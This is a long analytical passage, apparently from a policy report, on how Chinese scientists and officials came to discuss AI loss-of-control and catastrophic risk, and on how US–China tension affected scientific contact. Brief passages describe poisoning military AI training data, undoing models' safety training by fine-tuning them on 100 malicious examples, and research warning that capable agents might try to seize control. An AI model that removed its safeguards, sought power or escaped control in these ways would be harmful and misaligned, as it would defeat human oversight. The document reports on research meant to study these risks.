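Zeng Yi's survey provides evidence about opinion beyond the few who wrote papers. His team put 13 questions online between 18 May and 14 July 2021 and collected 1,032 valid replies (Zeng and Sun 2023, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*). About 29 percent of the participants were AI scholars or worked in AI development, 27 percent came from other natural sciences and 5 percent from the humanities and social sciences. Most of the rest had other occupations. Huang, as dean of BAAI, helped with early discussions and recruiting participants. Sixty-three participants held honours from BAAI or one of three professional societies.

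About 68 percent of participants said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77 percent said people should develop it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both opinions. Zeng and Sun found that participants supported development mainly because they hoped it would raise productivity. In the open-ended answers on risk, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control strong AI. Unemployment and inequality also came up often.

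Specialists were nearly as worried as the other participants. Among participants with honours, 72 percent saw an existential risk and 79 percent favoured development. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least supportive of development, but 64 percent still favoured it, a figure based on only about 55 people.

The researchers spread the questionnaire through their own WeChat contacts, among other channels, so the results do not represent the views of people in China, or even of Chinese AI researchers. People who care about strong AI were also more likely to answer. Saying yes to "existential risk" in a questionnaire also does not commit respondents to doing anything about it.

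Zeng and Sun also conclude that Chinese participants expect strong AI later than foreign experts do, but this does not follow from their figures. They compare the 89 percent who chose "after 2120" or an earlier date with a foreign survey in which the matching date for AI scholars was around 2109. That 89 percent includes everyone except those who said "never". Only about 5 percent of participants with honours expected autonomous AI to reach human level by 2030, which better shows how distant the danger seemed. Another 21 percent thought it would get no further than a fruit fly.

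Participants answered the survey more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but Zeng and Sun published the results only in March 2023. The survey is good evidence that many educated Chinese people already had the worry before ChatGPT, though its results could not have influenced anyone's thinking until they were published.

### How marginal was it?

Discussion of loss of control was marginal by the researchers' own account. Liu and colleagues wrote that China was behind the international frontier on AGI safety and that Chinese universities and companies gave it little attention. By early 2024, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety.

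Their own article had some official standing because it came out of a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government. The project's title pairs AI safety with *zizhu kekong*, a phrase meaning that China should control its own technology. Human control of AI was thus a small topic in a study of China's technological independence in the field. The journal's website shows almost 24,000 visits to the paper and no citations. Such counts miss a lot, but the paper does not seem to have started a field of research.

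Very little of this work reached international forums. The main exception was the Beijing AI Principles, which included a clause on AGI and superintelligence. Fu Ying's remarks to Kissinger in 2019 were another. The Peking University paper had an English abstract, but its argument was only in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced concern about losing control of AI to a small group in the late 2010s. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Published sources support their account, especially the exchange between Zhou and Huang and the Beijing principles a year later, but suggest a slightly wider group that included philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists. Singer and colleagues also claim that the concern entered policy in 2021 through the science ministry's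 ethical norms. This is less certain, because the norms' clause on human control was probably written with customers and operators in mind.

Most of the early writers were not the people who later spoke for China abroad. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable figures behind China's safety network. Of these, only Zeng had a leading part in the work described here, through his survey. Huang's influence is easier to see at BAAI, which joined the network. Chinese speakers and foreign ones, including Tegmark, discussed AI safety at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024.

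## How did US–China tension affect scientific contact from 2018 to 2022?

Scientific contact between the two countries became rarer and riskier, especially for researchers of Chinese origin in the United States. Four American measures caused much of this, and the pandemic made it worse. A few small private talks on military questions still began or continued during these years.

AI was especially exposed to the tension because so many of its researchers had moved from China to the United States. The Paulson Institute, an American body that promotes ties with China, estimated in 2020 that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent. Most of them worked for American companies and universities, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

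### Investigations of scientists

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, including by academics. Prosecutors brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, arguing that their links with colleagues in China had helped the Chinese government obtain sensitive technology. Most cases ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World. The department closed the programme in February 2022, saying that people had come to see it as treating Chinese Americans as disloyal.

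Few scientists faced charges, but many more changed their behaviour. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) reports a survey of over 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, in which 72 percent said they felt unsafe and 86 percent found it harder to recruit top international students than five years before. Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, adds that 61 percent had considered leaving the country and 45 percent were avoiding applying for federal grants. Worried people were probably more likely to respond, so these shares may be too high.

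Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, traced the affiliations on more than 200 million papers and found a steady rise in scientists returning to China. Departures from the United States grew by 75 percent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The Washington Times (2022) reported that nearly 1,500 scientists who had begun their careers in the United States switched to Chinese affiliations in 2021, and that computer science was among the fields with the largest outflows.

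In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used a "difference-in-differences" design, which compares changes over time in an affected group and a comparison group. They found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent, while researchers in China saw no such decline. Scientists in China also cited American work less, although Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. The economists think formal policy cannot explain all of this and blame a climate of perceived hostility. Their figures don't separate AI from other sciences.

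The best evidence on AI alone looks more reassuring. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American universities or companies, according to a news summary, Ben's Bites' *CEIP study*. But these researchers were established and already had jobs, and the study could not count students who decided not to come. Those students account for the larger effect that Flynn and colleagues measured.

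### Companies, visas and chips

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which meant that exports to them needed a licence. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 20 government bodies in Xinjiang, mostly police, and eight companies, including the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu and the speech-recognition firm iFLYTEK. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused them of taking part in the surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this seems to have been the first time the bureau had used the list against companies on human-rights grounds alone.

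The charge had been part of the AI ethics debate for years, and it fell on people who were writing ethics principles. Yin Qi of Megvii sat on the science ministry committee that had published China's national principles less than four months earlier. Export rules of this kind cover goods, software and technical know-how but not published research, yet universities still reacted. WorldECR (2019), a trade-law publication, noted that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed a joint project with SenseTime after the listing. No study has measured how many other projects the listing affected.

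In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on the F and J visas that universities use. It applied to those who had ever studied at, worked for, done research at or received money from an organisation that "implements or supports" China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to share technology between the armed forces and civilian bodies. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that the scope was unclear. A student with an entirely civilian project could still be ineligible because of an earlier degree.

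Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) estimated that the rule might keep out between 3,000 and 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Zhu (2021), writing in the state-owned China Daily, put that at about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The estimate depends on how officials interpret the rule. NextShark's *US Revokes Over 1,000 Visas From Chinese Grad Students and Researchers* reported that the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first months and had called the people affected a small subset of Chinese academics in the country. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, also thought the number small.

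The rule could end the US careers of the people it affected. The PIE News, which covers international education, described a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transport who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return, and had to continue remotely.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as a decisive shift because the new rules targeted the computing power that frontier AI needs, whereas earlier ones had mostly targeted particular firms. The controls cannot explain any of the declines in contact before October 2022.

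American chip controls probably added to existing secrecy about Chinese supercomputers. Chinese announcements of new supercomputers had often led to American sanctions, and several national supercomputing centres had ended up on the Entity List. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the chip controls may have given owners a further reason to keep quiet. This secrecy matters for safety as well as trade, because it is harder for outsiders to judge what a laboratory could build if they don't know what machines it has.

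### Politics or the pandemic?

COVID-19 stopped most travel between the two countries and moved conferences online from early 2020, and China kept strict limits on entry until January 2023. Any fall in joint research after 2019 could therefore be due to the pandemic rather than to disputes over espionage or chips.

The timing of the decline in joint research helps to separate the effects of political tension from those of the pandemic. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), which compares China, the European Union and the United States, finds that Chinese–American papers began to decline in 2019, before the pandemic. In 2021 they fell more sharply than Chinese–European papers, although the pandemic disrupted European travel too. The paper attributes part of the fall to politics on both sides, and reports that universities in both countries had tightened their rules on joint work. *A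 half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022) measures "affinity", or how closely two countries work together, adjusted for their size, and also dates the downturn to about 2019 in most disciplines. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023) finds the same date and rules out the mix of disciplines as the explanation.

Joint AI research grew more slowly but did not shrink in the same way. According to Stanford's AI Index, the number of joint Chinese–American AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but it rose by only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021, the smallest increase since 2010. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which cites these figures, describes a "significant contraction" of international work in fields such as machine learning. The 2.1 percent increase does not support that description.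 The paper has better evidence in the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country, which fell between 2020 and 2024. It connects this fall to reduced collaboration between China and the United States.

Japan, Canada, Italy, Australia, France and Spain all grew closer to both China and the United States in AI research between 2000 and 2021, according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026). Chinese researchers who could no longer easily work with Americans could still meet them through a third country.

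### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI after a short membership is the clearest case of a Chinese organisation leaving an open international body. The Partnership brought companies, charities and academics together to work out good practice on matters such as privacy and biased algorithms. Baidu was its first Chinese member, and the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, described its joining as "an important step toward building a truly global partnership", as CNN (2018) reported. The trade war was already under way when Baidu joined, and China blocked the services of some other members.

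Baidu had left the Partnership on AI by June 2020. It cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure, Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* in Wired. In a statement quoted by IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, the company said it still shared the Partnership's vision, was discussing renewal and remained "open to other opportunities to collaborate".

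Outside experts attributed Baidu's exit from the Partnership on AI to politics. Baidu could certainly have afforded the membership fee, which Wired estimated at a few hundred thousand dollars, since its 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion. Its stated reason, cost, could still be true, because companies under pressure do cancel memberships that bring them little, and this one may have brought Baidu less as relations soured. No published evidence shows that either government told the company to leave. The Partnership lost its only Chinese member while its American members were deciding what responsible AI meant.

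### Talks about weapons

The longest-lasting new channel opened in October 2019, the same month as the Entity List additions. Fu Ying of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and the second in Munich on 14 February 2020. The next three, up to October 2021, were online. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the talks.

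The meetings were small; more than 20 people took part in the fifth round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. Ryan Hass led the American project team, and his Chinese counterpart was Zhu Qichao, of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. The dialogue was unofficial, but Xiao and Zhu (2024) recalled in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the organisers invited official observers and sent summaries to both governments.

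The two sides kept everything confidential for over a year. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, then set out the four topics:

- whether some targets or areas should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons;
- how human oversight and proportionate force could prevent escalation;
- which data should be off limits for training, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data;
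- how the two countries might shape international rules.

Corrupted data is the least obvious of these dangers. A military AI system learns to recognise targets from examples. If an enemy slips false examples into its training data, the system may mistake a civilian building for a military one, and a commander who trusts it may attack. Both countries would have reason to avoid this even in a war, because neither could be sure of controlling the consequences.

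The experts agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, that people should keep appropriate oversight or control of them, and that the talks should continue. They also wanted better testing and more research on explainable AI. These results were modest, and agreeing to keep talking required no concessions. Fu thought a total ban on autonomous weapons was out of reach and militarisation "all but inevitable", so she preferred to apply existing law. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, to make clear what people still had to do at each level.

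By the fifth round the teams were comparing definitions and working through five imaginary crises in which autonomous systems might escalate a conflict. The work on definitions continued for years. In 2024 Xiao and Zhu claimed "consensus on 25 terms", although the two sides still differed over autonomy and intelligence. That claim may overstate the agreement. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American account published by Brookings the same month, reports that for the first six terms the teams compared the two governments' published definitions and did not try to write shared ones. Even so, the comparison could show an official where the same word meant different things in Washington and Beijing.

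By then the teams had also agreed that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had held 14 rounds of the dialogue by June 2026.

The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies ran a similar project on cyberattacks against the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. They met from 2017 to 2019 and then continued online. The Chinese experts included professors from the armed forces' National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. The Americans consulted a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command.

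Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021) explain in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* that an official who finds an intruder in a command network cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Some satellites and command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a strike meant for one can look like a strike on the other. The official may assume the worst, which increases the pressure to act first.

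The two teams published their study in English and Chinese, but could not agree on how the governments should begin. Washington wanted Beijing to admit that it had offensive cyber weapons, while Beijing wanted Washington to admit that American cyber weapons were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Chinese officials thought the two sides had to trust each other before they could make agreements, while American officials thought that making agreements would build trust.

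Other Track 2 meetings dealt with less dangerous subjects. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held three roundtables on AI in Beijing and Shanghai in January 2020, just before travel stopped. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations ran a dialogue on the digital economy that produced a consensus agreement every year from 2019 to 2022.

Not every security dialogue survived. The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), at an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, described a Track 1.5 series on nuclear policy that had run for about 15 years with about $5 million from the US Defense Department. The department ended its support in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and Beijing had kept refusing an official dialogue. Brookings and Tsinghua relied on foundations, which could be more patient than a government that wanted results.

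### Why military AI and nuclear command?

The sensitivity of military AI was a reason for the two rivals to discuss it unofficially, though Xiao and Zhu thought agreement would be easier on the social side of AI. Allen complained in 2020 of a "marked absence" of sustained official dialogue on AI and national security. Officials could discuss data privacy at the United Nations but had almost nowhere to discuss AI weapons with each other. Because much of the factual material was classified, the Carnegie and Shanghai teams worked only from public sources.

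Neither country wants an accidental war, so the experts could talk usefully without liking or trusting each other. Edelman told Hass in the Brookings podcast that the dialogue rested on "mutual interest" rather than trust. The experts could also draw on Cold War arms control as a model and on laws of war that both governments already accepted, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. General AI safety had no such rules, and few people outside a small circle thought that loss of control was urgent. Allen, by contrast, expected weapons to become harder to restrain once armies had built AI into their plans.

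Few scientists attended the talks, partly because security institutes and former officials organised them. This pattern lasted beyond 2022. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Only two, including IDAIS, were mainly about frontier safety.

### Less contact, or contact elsewhere?

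Tension mostly reduced scientific contact, though a small part of it moved into private meetings. The reduction affected thousands of students, laboratory heads and joint authors across the sciences. The private meetings involved a few dozen specialists in defence and diplomacy, most of whom had not been writing papers with foreign colleagues before. A meeting in Munich about autonomous weapons, for example, did not help a machine-learning researcher in Nanjing who had given up on an American doctorate.

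Open contact also continued where the United States was not the host. Zeng Yi's workshops with Cambridge and the work on UNESCO's recommendation went ahead in these years. Exchanges that needed an American visa, grant or laboratory suffered most.

The closed talks gave each side a set of people who knew the other's arguments. Hass later said that progress had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. But because the talks were secret, outside researchers could neither use nor check the results. At the fifth round, some participants asked for the next phase to produce something the public could read.

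## Why did Chinese scientists turn to frontier and catastrophic risk in 2023?

ChatGPT was probably the main reason. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and within months scientists in many countries were speaking of advanced AI as a serious danger. Foreign invitations, rather than ChatGPT, explain much about which Chinese scientists spoke up and why they did so mostly at events organised by foreigners. The Chinese government's main statement on AI governance came in October 2023, too late to have prompted the first signatures, though it probably made later participation safer. The wish for international standing explains the participation of institutes and companies better than that of the individuals who signed first.

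### Two letters in the spring

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Zeng Yi signed it, according to MIRI. The letter went further than the Chinese principles and norms he had helped write, which called on developers to be careful. Zeng had already worked on the subject, and that same month he published his survey of Chinese opinion on strong AI, which dated from 2021.

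The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, followed with a one-sentence statement on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that its short text was meant to make this easier. Signatories did not have to agree on a pause, a law or a date.

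The next day, TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories, or fewer than one in a hundred. They were Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The list grew afterwards, and at least nine people on it gave posts in mainland China or at Chinese companies. The other six were:

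- Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute;
- Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University;
- Qin Hongwei, a research director at the facial-recognition company SenseTime;
- Zhang Hongyi, a research scientist at ByteDance, which owns TikTok;
- Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI;
- Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC.

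Three more signatories worked at Hong Kong universities, all in philosophy or law. The total therefore depends on who counts as a Chinese scientist, but it is small by any definition. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names are probably genuine. They are poor evidence of employers' positions, though, since neither SenseTime nor ByteDance itself signed anything.

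On 5 June, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023) proposed a Global AI Safety Committee with every country as a member. The proposal was more specific than the statement Zeng had just signed. It was also more political, since American non-profits had written both of that spring's texts and most countries had no part in them.

### Beijing in June, New York in July

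BAAI held its yearly conference in Beijing the same month. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Max Tegmark, whose book the Peking University team had used in 2021. The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* quotes Altman as saying that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is difficult and "requires the best minds from around the world".

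BAAI's role as host matters more here than who the guests were. Its head, Huang Tiejun, had co-written the 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI. Foreign warnings about AI therefore reached Chinese researchers through a state-backed institute in Beijing, and at least one of its leaders had shared the worry for years.

Britain then took the subject to the UN Security Council. The briefing was a signature event of Britain's July presidency and the Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by Security Council Report, an independent body that follows the Council's work. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), dates it to 18 July, not October as Singer and colleagues write. The two outside briefers were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

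Zeng called his speech a "personal view". He said that current AI, including generative AI, processes information without understanding it and so only seems intelligent. He thought it was misleading for a chatbot to use phrases such as "I think", since there is no "I" in the model. For the same reason, he said, people should not let AI make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries.

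He then told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such a system "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life". He added that in the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades.

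The long-term argument is familiar from Bostrom. The near-term argument is more unusual because the danger comes from a system's lack of understanding rather than its cleverness. It is also weaker, since Zeng did not explain how AI that manipulates people would cause human extinction.

His proposals were more conventional. He wanted humans to control every weapon that uses AI and always to make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. He warned that control fails if operators have to take in more information than they can handle. He also suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, because experts might agree more easily on scientific questions.

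China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked both briefers but was milder. He called AI a double-edged sword at an early stage of development, and worried about privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and use by terrorists. He wanted the UN to have the central role in coordination. SCMP took its headline, *China says AI should not become runaway horse*, from his speech, and MIRI quotes his demand that people be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His position on control was close to Zeng's, but his position on extinction was much weaker. The American delegate warned against using AI to censor or repress people, so the old argument over values continued.

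### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Third Belt and Road Forum, a summit in Beijing for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* describes the initiative as the most comprehensive document China had issued on international AI governance.

Much of it is about sovereignty and development, including the principles that countries should respect one another's sovereignty over AI, that all should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that developing countries should have more say. It also covers privacy and bias, which were common topics in the years when the discussion centered on ethics.

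The parts on safety call for joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals, and for testing based on how risky a system is. They also call for developers to make AI easier to explain and ensure that it "always remains under human control", close to the wording of the science ministry's 2021 norms. The government also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

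China's science ministry and nine other departments also finished rules on ethics review that month. The rules require outside expert review before development starts for certain research projects, including those on highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health. In the same weeks, an industry alliance and the state think tank CAICT announced a project on aligning AI with human values, which the alliance called "increasingly urgent".

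### Bletchley Park

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and focused it mainly on the gravest risks from frontier AI. Singer and colleagues write that the government considered China's presence critical, despite considerable controversy over the invitation. Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

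Both had a point. Truss's description fits the "content security" that dominated Chinese regulation, but the summit was about misuse and loss of control, which any country that builds frontier models can cause, whatever its politics. After the summit, Sunak told Elon Musk he was "pleased" with China's participation and called its signing of the same communiqué as everyone else "a good start".

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation. He spoke in the opening plenary, as did Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had restricted chip exports to China a year earlier. Wu cited Xi's initiative, called for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have a stronger voice, and offered more dialogue on AI safety. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent sent representatives, and Brian Tse attended for Concordia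 AI.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They resolved to support an inclusive research network on frontier AI safety and to continue a global dialogue.

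The declaration set no limits on companies and required little of Beijing. But by signing it, the Chinese government accepted the word "catastrophic" in an international text about frontier models. Neither the ethics texts of 2019 to 2021 nor Xi's initiative two weeks earlier had used that word about AI.

### The shock of ChatGPT

If ChatGPT caused the turn, Chinese scientists should have turned to these risks after its release in November 2022, at about the same time as foreign scientists. People with no record of worrying about AI should have joined the Chinese scientists. Chinese laboratories should also have begun to study the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

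Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that discussion of frontier safety "really took off" after ChatGPT's launch, speaking in a podcast named after her organisation's report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in 2023 that generative AI had left him "shocked and impressed", and noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan signed the extinction statement the day it was released that year, together with Hinton and Bengio.

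The laboratory work is the best evidence, because nobody needed a foreign invitation to do it. Concordia AI lists several papers from that autumn:

- A team at Fudan University surveyed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and warned that very capable ones "could potentially attempt to seize control of the world".
- Xiong Deyi's group at Tianjin University published one survey of methods for aligning language models and another of ways to test them, including for power-seeking.
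- Researchers from Peking University and elsewhere published a long survey of AI alignment. Gao Wen, another co-author of the 2021 paper on AGI, was among them.
- Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan and the University of California, Santa Barbara, retrained openly available models on 100 malicious examples. An hour's work for one graphics chip was enough to undo their safety training, while the models stayed useful for ordinary tasks.

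The models in that last experiment did not exist when the Peking University team wrote about AGI in 2021. By 2023, a Chinese researcher could download a model with safeguards and measure how easy the safeguards were to remove.

ChatGPT explains less about the scientists who were already worried. Zeng, Huang and Gao had all published on the subject before, and Zeng's speech in New York shows that he did not regard generative AI as real progress towards superintelligence. The new systems probably enlarged his audience more than they changed his mind. ChatGPT also reached laboratories everywhere, so it cannot explain why only three Chinese experts were among the first 370 signatories.

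### Invitations from abroad

The competing explanation is that invitations from foreign organisers drove the turn. If so, Chinese scientists should appear mainly at events where foreigners chose the guests, the people invited should be those foreigners already knew, and there should be little activity in China.

American non-profits organized both of the spring letters. Britain convened the Security Council meeting and the Bletchley summit. The October meeting at Ditchley Park, which began the IDAIS series, was also in England, although two of its four conveners were Chinese, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

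Zeng also had personal ties to Britain. Arab News' *UN Security council warns of 'very serious consequences for global peace'* (2023) describes him as co-director of a China–UK research centre for AI ethics and governance. His Cambridge co-author from 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also signed the extinction statement. These ties would have made Zeng easy to find for a British official who wanted a Chinese scientist for the Council.

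Chinese institutions were also active at home. BAAI invited the foreigners to Beijing, and the autumn's technical papers came from Chinese universities. Concordia AI released a report in Chinese on the risks of frontier models at a forum on 29 October, before the Bletchley summit. These papers and events are real, though Concordia AI's newsletter probably plays up such activity because the organisation exists to promote cooperation on safety.

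Reporting in English probably exaggerates how much the Chinese discussion depended on foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety, and says Western media have covered them less than some others. Readers who learn about Chinese concern from foreign petitions and summits tend to hear about the scientists whom foreigners invited.

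British and American organisers took up frontier risk in 2023 largely because of the new models. Their invitations to Chinese scientists therefore better explain how Chinese concern became visible abroad, and who came to represent it, than why it arose.

### Permission from Beijing

Chinese professors pay attention to what their government will tolerate. If a signal from Beijing caused scientists to turn to frontier and catastrophic risk, an official text should have appeared first, and the scientists should have used similar words afterwards.

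Scientists mostly acted before the government did. Zeng signed in March and three scientists signed in May, while Xi's initiative came in October. Scientists also wrote about extinction and superintelligence, while officials wrote about terrorists, sovereignty and human control. Domestic policy was loosening that summer. The final rules on generative AI, issued in July, gave development and safety equal emphasis after a more restrictive draft. Singer and colleagues link the change to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the pandemic. Both versions dealt mainly with politically sensitive content.

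A weaker version of the explanation fits the evidence better. The State Council had asked for work on AI safety in 2017, and the 2021 norms required human control, so the subject was never forbidden. But in March 2023, scientists could not know how officials would react to a public warning of extinction made alongside foreigners. That became clear gradually, starting in July, when the ambassador thanked Zeng. The next day Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, printed a version of Zeng's speech, quoted by MIRI, that included the warning about extinction. Zeng also joined the UN's advisory body on AI, which Guterres set up in October with two Chinese members out of 38.

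More senior people then came forward. In October, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi co-wrote an article with foreign scientists on the risks of advanced AI. Officials' calm response over the summer may have reassured them. Xi's speech is very unlikely to have prompted them, because it came only a few days before the article, and a paper with 24 authors takes longer than that to write.

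Singer and colleagues think influence ran at least partly from scientists to officials. They argue that the presence of prominent Chinese figures in the May statement and at Bletchley made AI safety a legitimate policy topic, though one ranking below economic growth. The sequence of events supports this view, although the initiative's line about human control was already in the 2021 norms.

### Standing abroad

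Scientists and institutes like to be heard, and China's government has said for years that it wants a larger part in making international rules. If a desire for influence drove the turn, we would expect Chinese participants to have joined the most prestigious forums, changed topics when the forums' agendas changed, cared a good deal about representation, and made few commitments.

Chinese officials at Bletchley fit the description well. Wu's speech was partly about who gets a voice, and the declaration he signed was not binding. Singer and colleagues judge that the government later supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. BAAI benefited from having Altman and Hinton on its programme, and Alibaba and Tencent from appearing at a summit with the American laboratories.

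The explanation is weaker for the people who signed early. Zeng had already helped write a UNESCO recommendation and did not need a petition to be known abroad. The pause letter was also a poor way to win favour at home, because it called for a six-month pause in an industry the state wanted to expand. Yao had already won the Turing Award, and he has spoken as bluntly in China as abroad. He told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

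The timing of the turn in 2023 doesn't show whether Chinese scientists wanted international prestige or were reacting to ChatGPT, because international forums also turned to these risks after ChatGPT. Later events are better evidence. In January 2025, France and India announced AI safety bodies without mentioning that advanced systems might be hard to control, and Singer and colleagues report that AI safety institutes had generally become less interested in catastrophic risk by then. The Chinese network that Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build launched the next month with catastrophic risk still among its central concerns. People who cared only about prestige would probably have dropped it.

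### Ethics specialists and newcomers

Zeng is the clearest example of an ethics specialist who became a spokesman on safety. The posts listed below his June 2023 essay already included one at a centre for AI ethics and one at the Center for Long-term AI. Foreign organisers could invite him as a scientist, an ethicist or someone close to Chinese policy.

He seems to have considered ethics and safety part of the same field. In the essay he wanted AI to develop "ethically and safely". In his speech to the Security Council, he discussed a project that uses AI to compare World Heritage Sites, and then the possibility that superintelligence would wipe people out. The Beijing AI Principles had already listed superintelligence alongside privacy and fairness, so he mostly needed to give it more emphasis rather than take up a new subject.

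Others came through the ministry's committee, among them Xue, Gao Qiqi and Zhou Bowen, who later headed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The committee had brought together people who knew both AI and government before frontier risk became an international subject, so its members were obvious candidates when foreign scientists wanted Chinese co-authors on governance in 2023.

The newcomers were mostly computer scientists and people from companies. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan and the signatories from SenseTime and ByteDance had no visible part in drafting the principles of 2019 to 2021, though some of them may have worried privately for years before they were ready to say so in public. They added technical authority. A warning about superintelligence is harder to dismiss when it comes from China's only Turing Award winner or a former president of Baidu than when it comes from a professor of ethics.

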